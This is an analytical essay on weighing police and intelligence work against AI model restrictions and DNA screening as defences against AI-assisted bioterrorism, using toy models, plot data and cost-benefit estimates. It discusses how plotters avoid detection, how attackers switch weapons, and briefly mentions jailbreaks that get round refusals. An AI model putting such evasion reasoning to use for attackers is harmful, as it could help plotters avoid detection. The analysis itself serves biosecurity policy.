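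The table compares doubling λ with restricting models enough that half the plotters return to their old preparation time and chance of success, while the other half get around the restrictions.

| Situation | Expected attacks a year | Attacks saved a year | Share of attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.120 | | |
| AI and no response | 0.439 | 0 | 100% |
| Double the chance of discovery | 0.241 | 0.198 | 55% |
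| Restrict models | 0.280 | 0.159 | 64% |
| Both | 0.139 | 0.300 | 32% |

The attacks that each measure prevents on its own add up to 0.357, but the two together prevent only 0.300. By this count they are substitutes, because restrictions sometimes prevent an attack that better policing would have stopped anyway. But they are complements in proportional terms, because restrictions prevent 36% of attacks when policing is unchanged and 42% when it is better. If neither measure affected how well the other worked, 35% of attacks (55% of 64%) would remain with both in place, but the actual figure is 32%.

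A government deciding what to buy should judge defences by how many attacks they prevent, since attacks are what kill people. Better policing reduces the number of attacks that restrictions prevent from 0.159 a year to 0.102, but restrictions are still well worth having if they are cheap. Using both defences prevents about 50% more attacks than better policing alone, so one defence is not enough even though the two are "substitutes".

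The proportional gain comes entirely from T, because restrictions also make preparation take longer, giving the police extra months they can use. If restrictions lowered only the chance of technical success, the remaining shares would multiply exactly.

There is almost no overlap for plotters who are hard to find, because police catch so few of them that restrictions rarely duplicate police work. If λ doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the separate savings add up to 0.278 and the joint saving is 0.271. However, this calculation treats all plotters as alike, and the joint benefit would be smaller if the people who avoid the police also get round the restrictions.

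### Does difficulty expose plotters?

The model assumes that a harder project keeps a plotter exposed to detection for longer. Each failed experiment may make Martin, the invented lone attacker, order again or ask for help. Good advice from a chatbot could make both unnecessary.

In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Edward Kaplan of Yale University used court records to date the beginning of plots against Americans between September 2001 and June 2011. He estimated that the plots lasted 270 days on average, with 95% lasting between 33 and 750 days. Khalid Aldawsari, the student in Texas whose chemical order exposed him, had been plotting for between four and eleven months.

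Of Kaplan's 35 plots, 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack. At 270 days each, the 35 plots lasted about 310 months in total, so 28 arrests imply a discovery rate of about 0.09 a month, close to the model's 0.1. This is only a rough check, because Kaplan left out plots that fizzled, some of the arrests ended stings in which the FBI could influence the timing, and nearly all the plots involved conventional weapons.

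Kaplan also calculated that about three plots were under way at any one time, by multiplying the number that began each year by their average length. If AI shortened plots, this number would fall even if just as many began each year, and an agency that judged the threat by its number of open cases might think the threat was falling.

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) provides better evidence on exposure. It analyses 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015 by length, preparation and number of participants. Many plots are missing some of these details, so each part of the table covers a different subset.

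| Feature of the plot | Category | Fully or partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Length of planning | Up to 21 days | 83% |
| | 22 to 90 days | 66% |
| | 91 to 120 days | 38% |
| | Over 120 days | 60% |
| Known preparatory acts | 0 to 2 | 68% |
| | 3 to 5 | 61% |
| | 6 to 10 | 54% |
| | More than 10 | 23% |
| Participants | 1 | 50% |
| | 2 or 3 | 61% |
| | 4 or more | 73% |

The figures on preparatory acts, such as meetings and weapons purchases, fit the idea that plotters are more likely to be exposed when an attack is difficult. But most of the records of these acts came from indictments, and agents who watch a suspect for a year will record more of his meetings than agents who reconstruct an attack afterwards. Some plots may therefore have long lists of acts because police were already watching the plotters.

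The figures on plot length give more qualified support. Plots of up to three weeks were the most successful, but those of more than four months were more successful than those of three to four months. Only 16 plots lasted three to four months, so the dip may be chance. People who manage to plot for a long time may also be more careful.

The figures on group size contradict the idea that larger groups are more likely to be exposed. START suggests that members of a group can share the preparation so that no one person attracts attention, though it calls this explanation largely conjecture. People who can recruit helpers may also already be more capable. A study led by Jonathan Kenyon of the prison and probation service for England and Wales found a similar pattern. According to Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, 30% of lone attackers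 completed their plan, compared with 40% of pairs and 41% of people in groups.

Risk Management Solutions, a company that models disasters, has claimed the opposite. According to ProgramBusiness, the company estimates that the authorities are twice as likely to foil a cell of three as a lone terrorist, and have a 95% chance of foiling a cell of ten. Those figures are roughly what you would get if each member independently had a 26% chance of exposing the plot. START's and Kenyon's counts of actual cases deserve more weight, because the company's figures come from a commercial model.

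Difficult plots seem to need more people. Cision's *Was the apprehension of the Birmingham suicide bombers inevitable?*, a press release about an index of terrorist attacks, reports that the more complex attacks involved more perpetrators, and that all but one of the 11 most complex required training. Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that al-Qaeda's wider movement succeeded more often than its core organisation up to 2003, but that the core caused far more casualties. A lower success rate for elaborate plots is therefore only limited reassurance if the few that succeed cause the most casualties.

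The evidence on group size is also a reason to worry about AI. Accomplices seem to help attackers more than they hinder them, so the tailored advice that Kempkey and colleagues describe, which requires no accomplice, could help a lone attacker a lot.

The model also simplifies by assuming a constant chance of discovery. START (2017) found that the authorities intercepted most foiled jihadist plots in the United States at a very early stage, and that, excluding stings, relatively few had progressed far. If police mostly find people when they first talk about attacking, shortening or lengthening the laboratory work matters less than the model implies. But when police stop a plot in its first month, we can't tell how many clues it would have produced in its tenth. A biological plot also involves a long period of buying and practising that many bomb plots lack.

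Nobody appears to have measured whether AI shortens a real plot. The nearest evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, where beginners with mid-2025 AI models grew cells about six days sooner, far less than the six months in the model.

Risk estimates can easily leave out the help AI might give attackers in avoiding detection. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would raise the annual chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the estimate with AI. Righetti expects that a planning coach could help someone avoid the police, but his summary table uses the same figures for being caught or stopped with and without AI. The estimated increase therefore comes from more people being able to make a virus and more of them trying. If AI also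 helps them stay hidden, the true increase would be larger than his central estimate, other things being equal.

### How many steps and how hard

In the model, s is a single number, but an attacker has to complete several steps to carry out a biological attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the small number with many. They assumed that more powerful actors are rarer and have a better chance at each step. Under these assumptions, the likely culprit behind a biological attack is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

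An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 20% chance of completing any one step, and ten powerful actors, each with a 90% chance. If an attack takes eight steps, about four of the powerful actors would succeed (10 × 0.9⁸) and almost certainly none of the weak ones (10,000 × 0.2⁸, or 0.03). If it takes four steps, about seven powerful actors and 16 weak ones would succeed. Removing four steps increases the number of powerful actors who succeed by about half, but it makes the weak actors the larger danger.

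Sandberg and Nelson's chain doesn't include time or police, but the two models are easy to combine. Each step in the chain reduces s, because the attacker may fail at it, and adds to T, because it takes time. An AI model that removes a step therefore raises s and reduces T. The effect would be worst among weak actors, who include the loners that intelligence services find hardest to notice.

When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed. Restricting help with the easy steps would therefore barely change s, although it might still delay the attacker by some weeks. Developers have most reason to restrict help with the step where people currently fail.

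Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security used the same idea to argue for relying on intelligence gathering. His *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) claims that testing whether a newly designed agent spreads in the real world is vastly harder than any other step. How a disease spreads depends mostly on its hosts and their behaviour, so a designer cannot calculate it from the genes and has to test the agent again after every change. Montague thinks AI can't remove this obstacle, because the designer lacks data about the world rather than reasoning ability.

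He argues that only a well-funded organisation could afford such tests, and that they would leave a large trail for intelligence agencies to find. An organisation of that size could easily get round controls like DNA screening, so he would put less emphasis on these and more on intelligence. He would even prefer attackers to use legitimate suppliers, because that makes them easier to detect.

If Montague is right, actor-focused measures can replace many of the model-focused ones. But his argument covers new agents, and an attacker who copies a known one can skip the testing because natural outbreaks have already shown that it spreads. Montague accepts that smallpox is such an exception. He thinks existing vaccines and knowledge would probably allow the world to contain it, but that would make a great deal depend on a quick response. He also gives no calculation for his estimate that spread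 testing is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

Montague's case for intelligence work also depends on attacks being difficult. The attackers he describes are visible because their project is enormous. If a technology made the project smaller, they would become both harder to find and more likely to succeed. Montague gives reasons to doubt that technology will do this for testing how well an agent spreads, but for known agents the difficulty lies in laboratory skills that a model might teach.

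People who expect weaker attackers reach a different conclusion about spending. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became available. This view supports both lines of defence, and the post recommends DNA screening, better safeguards on AI, and more spending on intelligence and disruption.

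### What a blocked attacker does next

Preventing one kind of attack may only lead to another. This is displacement, which economists who study terrorism usually call transference or substitution. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from Walter Enders and Todd Sandler. After airports in the United States and elsewhere began to use metal detectors in January 1973, aircraft hijackings fell steeply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years. Terrorists mainly switched to kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking in the 1970s. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds fell, but attacks on diplomats elsewhere increased.

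Attackers found ways round airport metal detectors. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, as some people smuggled plastic guns aboard or threatened to light bottles of liquid they said was flammable. Developers who patch a chatbot against one trick face the same problem, because attackers can look for another.

In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, a terrorist group divides limited resources between targets. Defending one target shifts some of the group's effort to another, while capturing terrorists or destroying their assets reduces its total resources, so attacks on all targets decrease. This is an advantage of actor-focused measures, since a man in prison has few ways to attack, whereas a man refused by a chatbot can try another chatbot or buy a knife.

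Pursuing terrorists can also provoke more violence. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their previous level. An air raid is a poor guide to the effect of arresting one person for trying to grow a pathogen, but heavy-handed policing might still discourage relatives and neighbours from giving tips that the police need.

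The figures on displacement from CBRN weapons rest on less evidence, the 32 abandoned plots in Binder's data. Of these, 38% led to a conventional plot. In one of these, a British couple planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then turned to TATP, a homemade explosive. The Sydney cell switched twice. By Binder's account, it had already dropped one plan for a chemical attack before it tried to bomb the aircraft.

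The true share could be lower than 38%, since researchers are more likely to hear about an abandoned plot if police later catch the plotters doing something else. It could also be higher, because some successful bombers may have looked into poisons first without anyone finding out. Still, most of the abandoned plots are not known to have led to a conventional one, so displacement probably cancels only part of the benefit of blocking a weapon.

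Binder remarks that a government might prefer not to divert somebody from a CBRN plot. His point is partly about detection, since he would also weigh the risk that each kind of plot stays undetected. Somebody who switches from a toxin to a knife needs almost no preparation. In the model, diverting him raises s and cuts T.

Whether to divert him therefore depends on the weapon he would give up. Suppose a bomb plot has a 30% chance of killing ten people, or three deaths on average, and 38% of diverted plotters turn to bombs. Diverting a plotter then causes about 1.1 bombing deaths on average. If his ricin plot had a 5% chance of killing two people, diverting him prevents only 0.1 deaths on average, and the government has made matters worse. If he was working on a contagious disease with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people, diverting him prevents ten deaths on average. These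 numbers are invented, but diverting him from the contagious disease would be justified even if its chance of success were several times smaller.

An AI company can't reason this way, because when it writes a filter it doesn't know who will trigger it or whether the police are watching that person. It would make no sense for the company to teach people to make ricin because they might otherwise build bombs. But it can restrict help with conventional weapons too, so that the easiest alternative does not get easier.

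### Who has a reason to pay?

Governments might neglect one line of defence even if they knew the right balance. Arce and Sandler (2005) argue in *Counterterrorism* that countries tend to spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on pursuing terrorists. A country that destroys a terrorist group protects every country the group might have attacked, but bears the cost alone. If it guards its own buildings instead, it keeps most of the benefit and may push attacks towards its neighbours.

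Suppose two countries face the same group, and that pursuing it would cost 6 and save each country 4. Together they would spend 6 to save 8, but neither will act alone, because it would spend 6 to save itself only 4. Now suppose that guards cost a country 3, save it 4 and shift 2 of harm to the other country. Each country hires guards because it gains 1 by doing so, but it loses 2 from the other's guards, so both end up worse off than if neither had hired them.

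The argument that actor-focused measures need money more than model-focused ones is strongest for a group that threatens many countries, or for a plotter who might start a pandemic, since whoever catches him protects the whole world. It is weaker for a lone attacker who would poison people in his own town, because his own government would get nearly all the benefit of catching him and so has good reason to pay.

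The argument also doesn't show that restrictions on models are over-funded. Like guards, they make attacks harder, but a guard protects whoever pays for him. An AI company that refuses to help with a pathogen protects everybody, while it alone annoys its customers and loses business. In this respect its restrictions are more like the pursuit of terrorists, and by the same logic we should expect companies to provide too few of them. DNA suppliers that pay for screening are in much the same position.

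Sandler's later paper with Siqueira, *Global Terrorism* (2006), makes a similar point about countries, finding that they always do too little to pre-empt terrorists. They do too much to deter attacks when only damage at home is at stake, but too little when terrorism also threatens their people and property abroad. A pandemic would do damage worldwide, so governments and companies probably under-invest in both lines of defence against it.

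Companies might respond to each other differently from governments that pursue the same terrorists. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, a country pursues terrorists less when another country pursues them more, because it can rely on the other's efforts. But a country has more reason to defend itself when its neighbour's defences divert attacks towards it. Similarly, if one AI company tightens its restrictions, the plotters it turns away may go to a competitor, which then has more reason to tighten its own. But the competitor also gains honest customers who were annoyed by the first company's restrictions, which gives it a reason to stay lax. A legal requirement on every company would remove the commercial advantage of staying lax.

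## Where would the next dollar do most good?

The best use of new money depends on how much harm an extra dollar would prevent in each programme. Economists call this marginal reasoning. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on investigators, who prevent 100 deaths, and $10 million on DNA screening, which prevents five. The investigators save more lives in total, and screening saves five times as many per dollar, but we can't tell from either figure where the next $10 million would do most good. Hiring more investigators may prevent almost no deaths if the existing ones already follow every good lead, but new staff might do more good than the existing ones if there is a backlog of credible warnings that nobody has time to read.

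The two lines of defence mostly draw on separate budgets, so each decision-maker faces a narrower choice. A company decides which safeguard to improve, a government or foundation decides where to put its uncommitted funds, and legislators decide which costs to impose on private firms. A law requiring suppliers to screen orders costs the government little, but suppliers and their customers have to pay for the screening.

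### What forecasters expect from safeguards

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological attacks is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

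The median expert put this at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants thought that would not happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Experts who expected this ability to take another five years may have imagined it arriving along with other dangerous abilities. They might give a figure below 1.5% on learning that it had come early and without the others.

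The estimate with safeguards is for a different scenario, in which AI lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if governments and companies adopted a package of safeguards. Under that package, developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round refusals), and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

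The package therefore cuts the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would avert at least 850 deaths a year on average, since an epidemic had to kill at least 100,000 people to count. But the forecast covers the package as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from screening and how much from the restrictions on models. If the measures overlap, either might achieve most of the drop alone. The package also includes no extra policing, so the forecast can't show whether safeguards or investigators would do more good.

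Experts saw slightly more danger in a high score on a virology test than in half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. I would expect consistent answers to show the reverse, because being able to make influenza is a far more direct step towards an epidemic. Small differences between the scenarios therefore deserve little weight.

A later exercise tested the forecasters against a real result. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported, asked the institute to collect predictions before the results were out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing how little AI had helped. They also thought that if a future trial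 found a fivefold improvement, the chance of an outbreak would only double. They evidently regard laboratory skill as one of several obstacles, which limits what any measure aimed at it can achieve.

### From a test result to deaths a year

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, tried to work out how many deaths a given test result implies. He models attacks by one to five people who take no orders from a group or state, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six numbers, four of which vary with the attacker's education. Where AI changes a number, the table gives its value with and without AI.

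| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try each year, per million able to succeed | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

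The number of people is the least uncertain input. Righetti started with US data on degrees, scaled them up to the world and excluded people who could not afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment.

The second row is much less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could manage it. He also allowed for attackers giving up, estimating that about half stop each time the effort doubles. Of those who work for a month, 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. A restriction on models that stretches a three-month project to six months could therefore make about half the remaining attackers give up, even if the project is still technically possible for all of them.

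The AI figures assume a trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. In Hong's trial, a rough 95% interval for the main result runs from nine points worse with AI to six points better, so mid-2025 models probably helped less than this, although participants had only eight weeks.

The practical obstacles are buying DNA, setting up a sterile laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti had no direct data on these, so he looked at comparisons as distant as plots against American presidents and high-value robberies. His report is inconsistent about the result for science graduates, giving 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. He left the figure unchanged in the AI scenario because he assumed that AI would help people plan, but that this would be cancelled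 out because the additional people able to make a virus would be less capable in other ways.

The estimate of how many people would attempt an attack is the weakest input about attackers. Righetti found roughly two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen a contagious agent if they had been able to make one. His estimate of how common such people are spans a hundredfold range, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

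The last two inputs are the same for everyone. Righetti estimates that a released virus has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. His simulations produce a median of 2,000 deaths a year without the new AI abilities and 14,000 with them. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 2,000 and 8,000, with similarly wide ranges.

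Multiplying the central figures in the table gives the expected number of attacks from each group. Biologists with PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people considered, but account for about three quarters of expected attacks before AI. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%. This weakens the case for relying on staff vetting, which can cover the biologists in sensitive laboratories but not 20 million graduates.

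Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people without PhDs who attempt an attack. Without it, and with the other central figures unchanged, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. The assumption is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do, but no laboratory trial can test it.

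As in the earlier example of ten attackers, neither line of defence has a mathematical advantage. Cutting any input by 10% for every group reduces expected deaths by 10%, so the choice depends on how much each 10% cut costs.

### What the defences cost now

Total American spending on counter-terrorism is a poor guide to that cost, because hardly any of it would help to find one person growing a virus in a flat. A study group convened by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put the total at about $175 billion for 2017, including wars overseas.

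Two offices in the Department of Homeland Security work closer to the problem. The Center for Prevention Programs and Partnerships awarded about $18 million in grants in 2024 for local efforts to stop people turning to violence, including threat assessment teams. It lost most of its staff in 2025. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which has provided radiation detectors and monitored city air for biological agents, received roughly $400 million a year. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed dissolving this office and giving its work to other parts of the department. The budget figures alone are not enough to tell whether this would save money on administration or lose experienced people.

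The FBI has a directorate for weapons of mass destruction and specialist coordinators in its field offices. In 2025 it moved many agents to immigration enforcement. The effect on its work against chemical and biological plots is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether another agent would restore lost capacity or add to a team that already has enough people.

The best available cost figures for DNA screening, cited by IFP, are $14.04 to check a customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. These exclude screening software, delayed orders, lost business and government inspections. IFP also estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. If so, returns on screening may rise before they diminish. Money that helps one more supplier screen voluntarily may achieve little while attackers have many others to choose from, but the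 same money could achieve a lot if it helps bring the last large suppliers under a common rule.

Model filters use computing power and annoy users. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of its filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it described a version that added about 1% and refused 0.05% of traffic. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the cost of developing the filters. No one has measured how much useful biological research the refusals delay.

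### How many deaths would a programme have to prevent?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have a way to judge security spending when nobody knows how well it works. They calculate how much a programme would have to prevent to justify its cost, then ask whether that is believable. If *p* is the annual chance of an attack without the programme, *L* the loss it would cause, *R* the share of that risk the programme removes and *C* its annual cost, the programme breaks even when

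p × L × R = C

*Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) applied this to the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to homeland security spending since 2001. To be justified, the spending would have had to prevent 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. The book concluded that much of the money was wasted.

A programme that costs $400 million a year, about as much as the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, would have to prevent about 46 deaths a year to break even. This uses Righetti's value of $8.75 million for each death prevented, a figure that American officials use to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. It reflects what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying.

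The next table compares those 46 deaths with Righetti's medians, on the assumption that Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would suffer 4% of the deaths worldwide.

| Scenario | Deaths counted | Expected deaths a year | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without new AI abilities | Worldwide | 2,000 | 2.3% |
| Without new AI abilities | American only | 80 | 57% |
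| With new AI abilities | Worldwide | 14,000 | 0.3% |
| With new AI abilities | American only | 560 | 8% |

A government that counts only its own citizens' deaths would find the programme hard to justify by this danger alone, unless AI had already increased the risk. If it counted everyone's deaths, even a very small effect would justify the programme. The result therefore depends more on whose deaths are counted than on whether AI has already increased the risk. The calculation also undervalues the real office, which works on chemical and radiological threats too.

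Smaller programmes need to prevent far fewer deaths to break even. CP3's $18 million in grants would do so by preventing about two deaths a year, fewer than the three girls killed in Southport. If the world's DNA suppliers had 100,000 new customers a year, checking each at $14.04 would cost $1.4 million and would break even by preventing one death every six years. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, a filter that added 1% to that cost would take $100 million and need to prevent 11 deaths a year. A filter that added 24% would cost $2.4 billion and need to prevent 274, so making filters more efficient can matter as much as making them stricter.

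### When one rare loss outweighs the rest

Critics of this method argue that it works for car bombs, where *p* and *L* come from experience, but gives false confidence about pandemics, where the answer depends on a guess at *p*.

Righetti points to a dispute over nuclear terrorism in which similar models gave very different results. Matthew Bunn of Harvard used illustrative assumptions that implied a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. Mueller listed 20 obstacles terrorists would have to overcome and showed that even a 50% chance of overcoming each left odds of about one in a million. Long chains like Mueller's can make an attack look too unlikely if they treat the steps as independent. But Bunn's result depended on how many groups would try and how well they would do, and nobody could observe either.

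Extreme outcomes also affect Righetti's own estimate. His figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. A government that wants to minimise deaths on average should use the mean, which is higher because it reflects the rare cases with very many deaths. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary this much, the mean would be about four times the median. However, a few enormous historical epidemics account for much of the average death toll. Leaving out those that killed more than 100 million people lowers most estimates of the average from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

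A government that counts extreme losses when it values these defences should do the same for every other use of the money. Vaccines and disease surveillance would also reduce deaths from natural pandemics, so the next dollar might do more good spent on them than on either actor-focused or model-focused defences. Righetti calls for targeted safeguards and says that governments should weigh the danger of AI-enabled attacks against natural pandemics and global health.

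### Costs that no budget includes

A break-even calculation can include harm to innocent people, although any dollar value placed on it is debatable. Suppose a mistaken police visit does $50,000 of harm. If 90% of OpenAI's roughly 800 referrals a year were mistaken, the harm would be $36 million, and the referrals would have to prevent about four deaths to offset it. If police instead visited all 120,000 innocent people flagged in the earlier chatbot example, the harm would be $6 billion, and the visits would have to prevent nearly 700 deaths. Whether monitoring is worthwhile can therefore depend on how many people it refers to the police.

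Restrictions on models limit people's freedom too. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service as busy as ChatGPT would refuse more than a million prompts a day. The package in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would also forbid developers to release the weights of frontier models, which would give a few companies more control over who may use the technology. The forecast drop from 1.25% to 0.4% does not account for these losses.

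Some losses can't simply be added up and weighed against the benefits. A surveillance programme that mostly burdens one religious minority is worse than the sum of its harms suggests, and a right to private conversation would mean little if a government could override it whenever the expected benefit was large enough. Legislators can first set limits on unequal burdens and on intrusions into private conversation, then look for the cheapest protection within those limits.

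### Which additions look cheapest

The best use of the next dollar depends on who is spending it. For an AI company, it is probably a more accurate biology filter, since one can run on little computing power and a wrong refusal usually does little harm. The filter would help most while the company's model is well ahead of open-weight alternatives. Once they catch up, the same money might do more good if spent on specialists to review suspicious accounts.

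For governments, enforcing DNA screening looks like the strongest candidate on current evidence. The checks are cheap, they work even when nobody suspects the buyer, and NIST still needs funding to carry out its duty to test suppliers. The size of the benefit is less certain. The median expert in the institute's survey thought that only about 10% of science graduates could obtain the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus even without mandatory screening, while another cluster of experts gave much higher figures. Enforcement would prevent more if the higher figures are right, and they get some support from the fact that 36 suppliers shipped fragments of that virus to testers.

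Among actor-focused defences, the evidence from Southport supports funding a team to combine and follow up existing warnings before funding software to search for new ones. The team would also deal with far more common kinds of violence, so it could justify its cost even if it never encountered a biological plot.

Some of the next dollars should pay for better estimates. A laboratory trial with 2026 models would show whether Righetti's threshold for science graduates is close. Police and intelligence agencies could use their closed files to narrow the hundredfold range for how many people would attempt an attack, without publishing names. Either result could change which defence looks cheapest, and governments would not have to cut existing defences while they wait.
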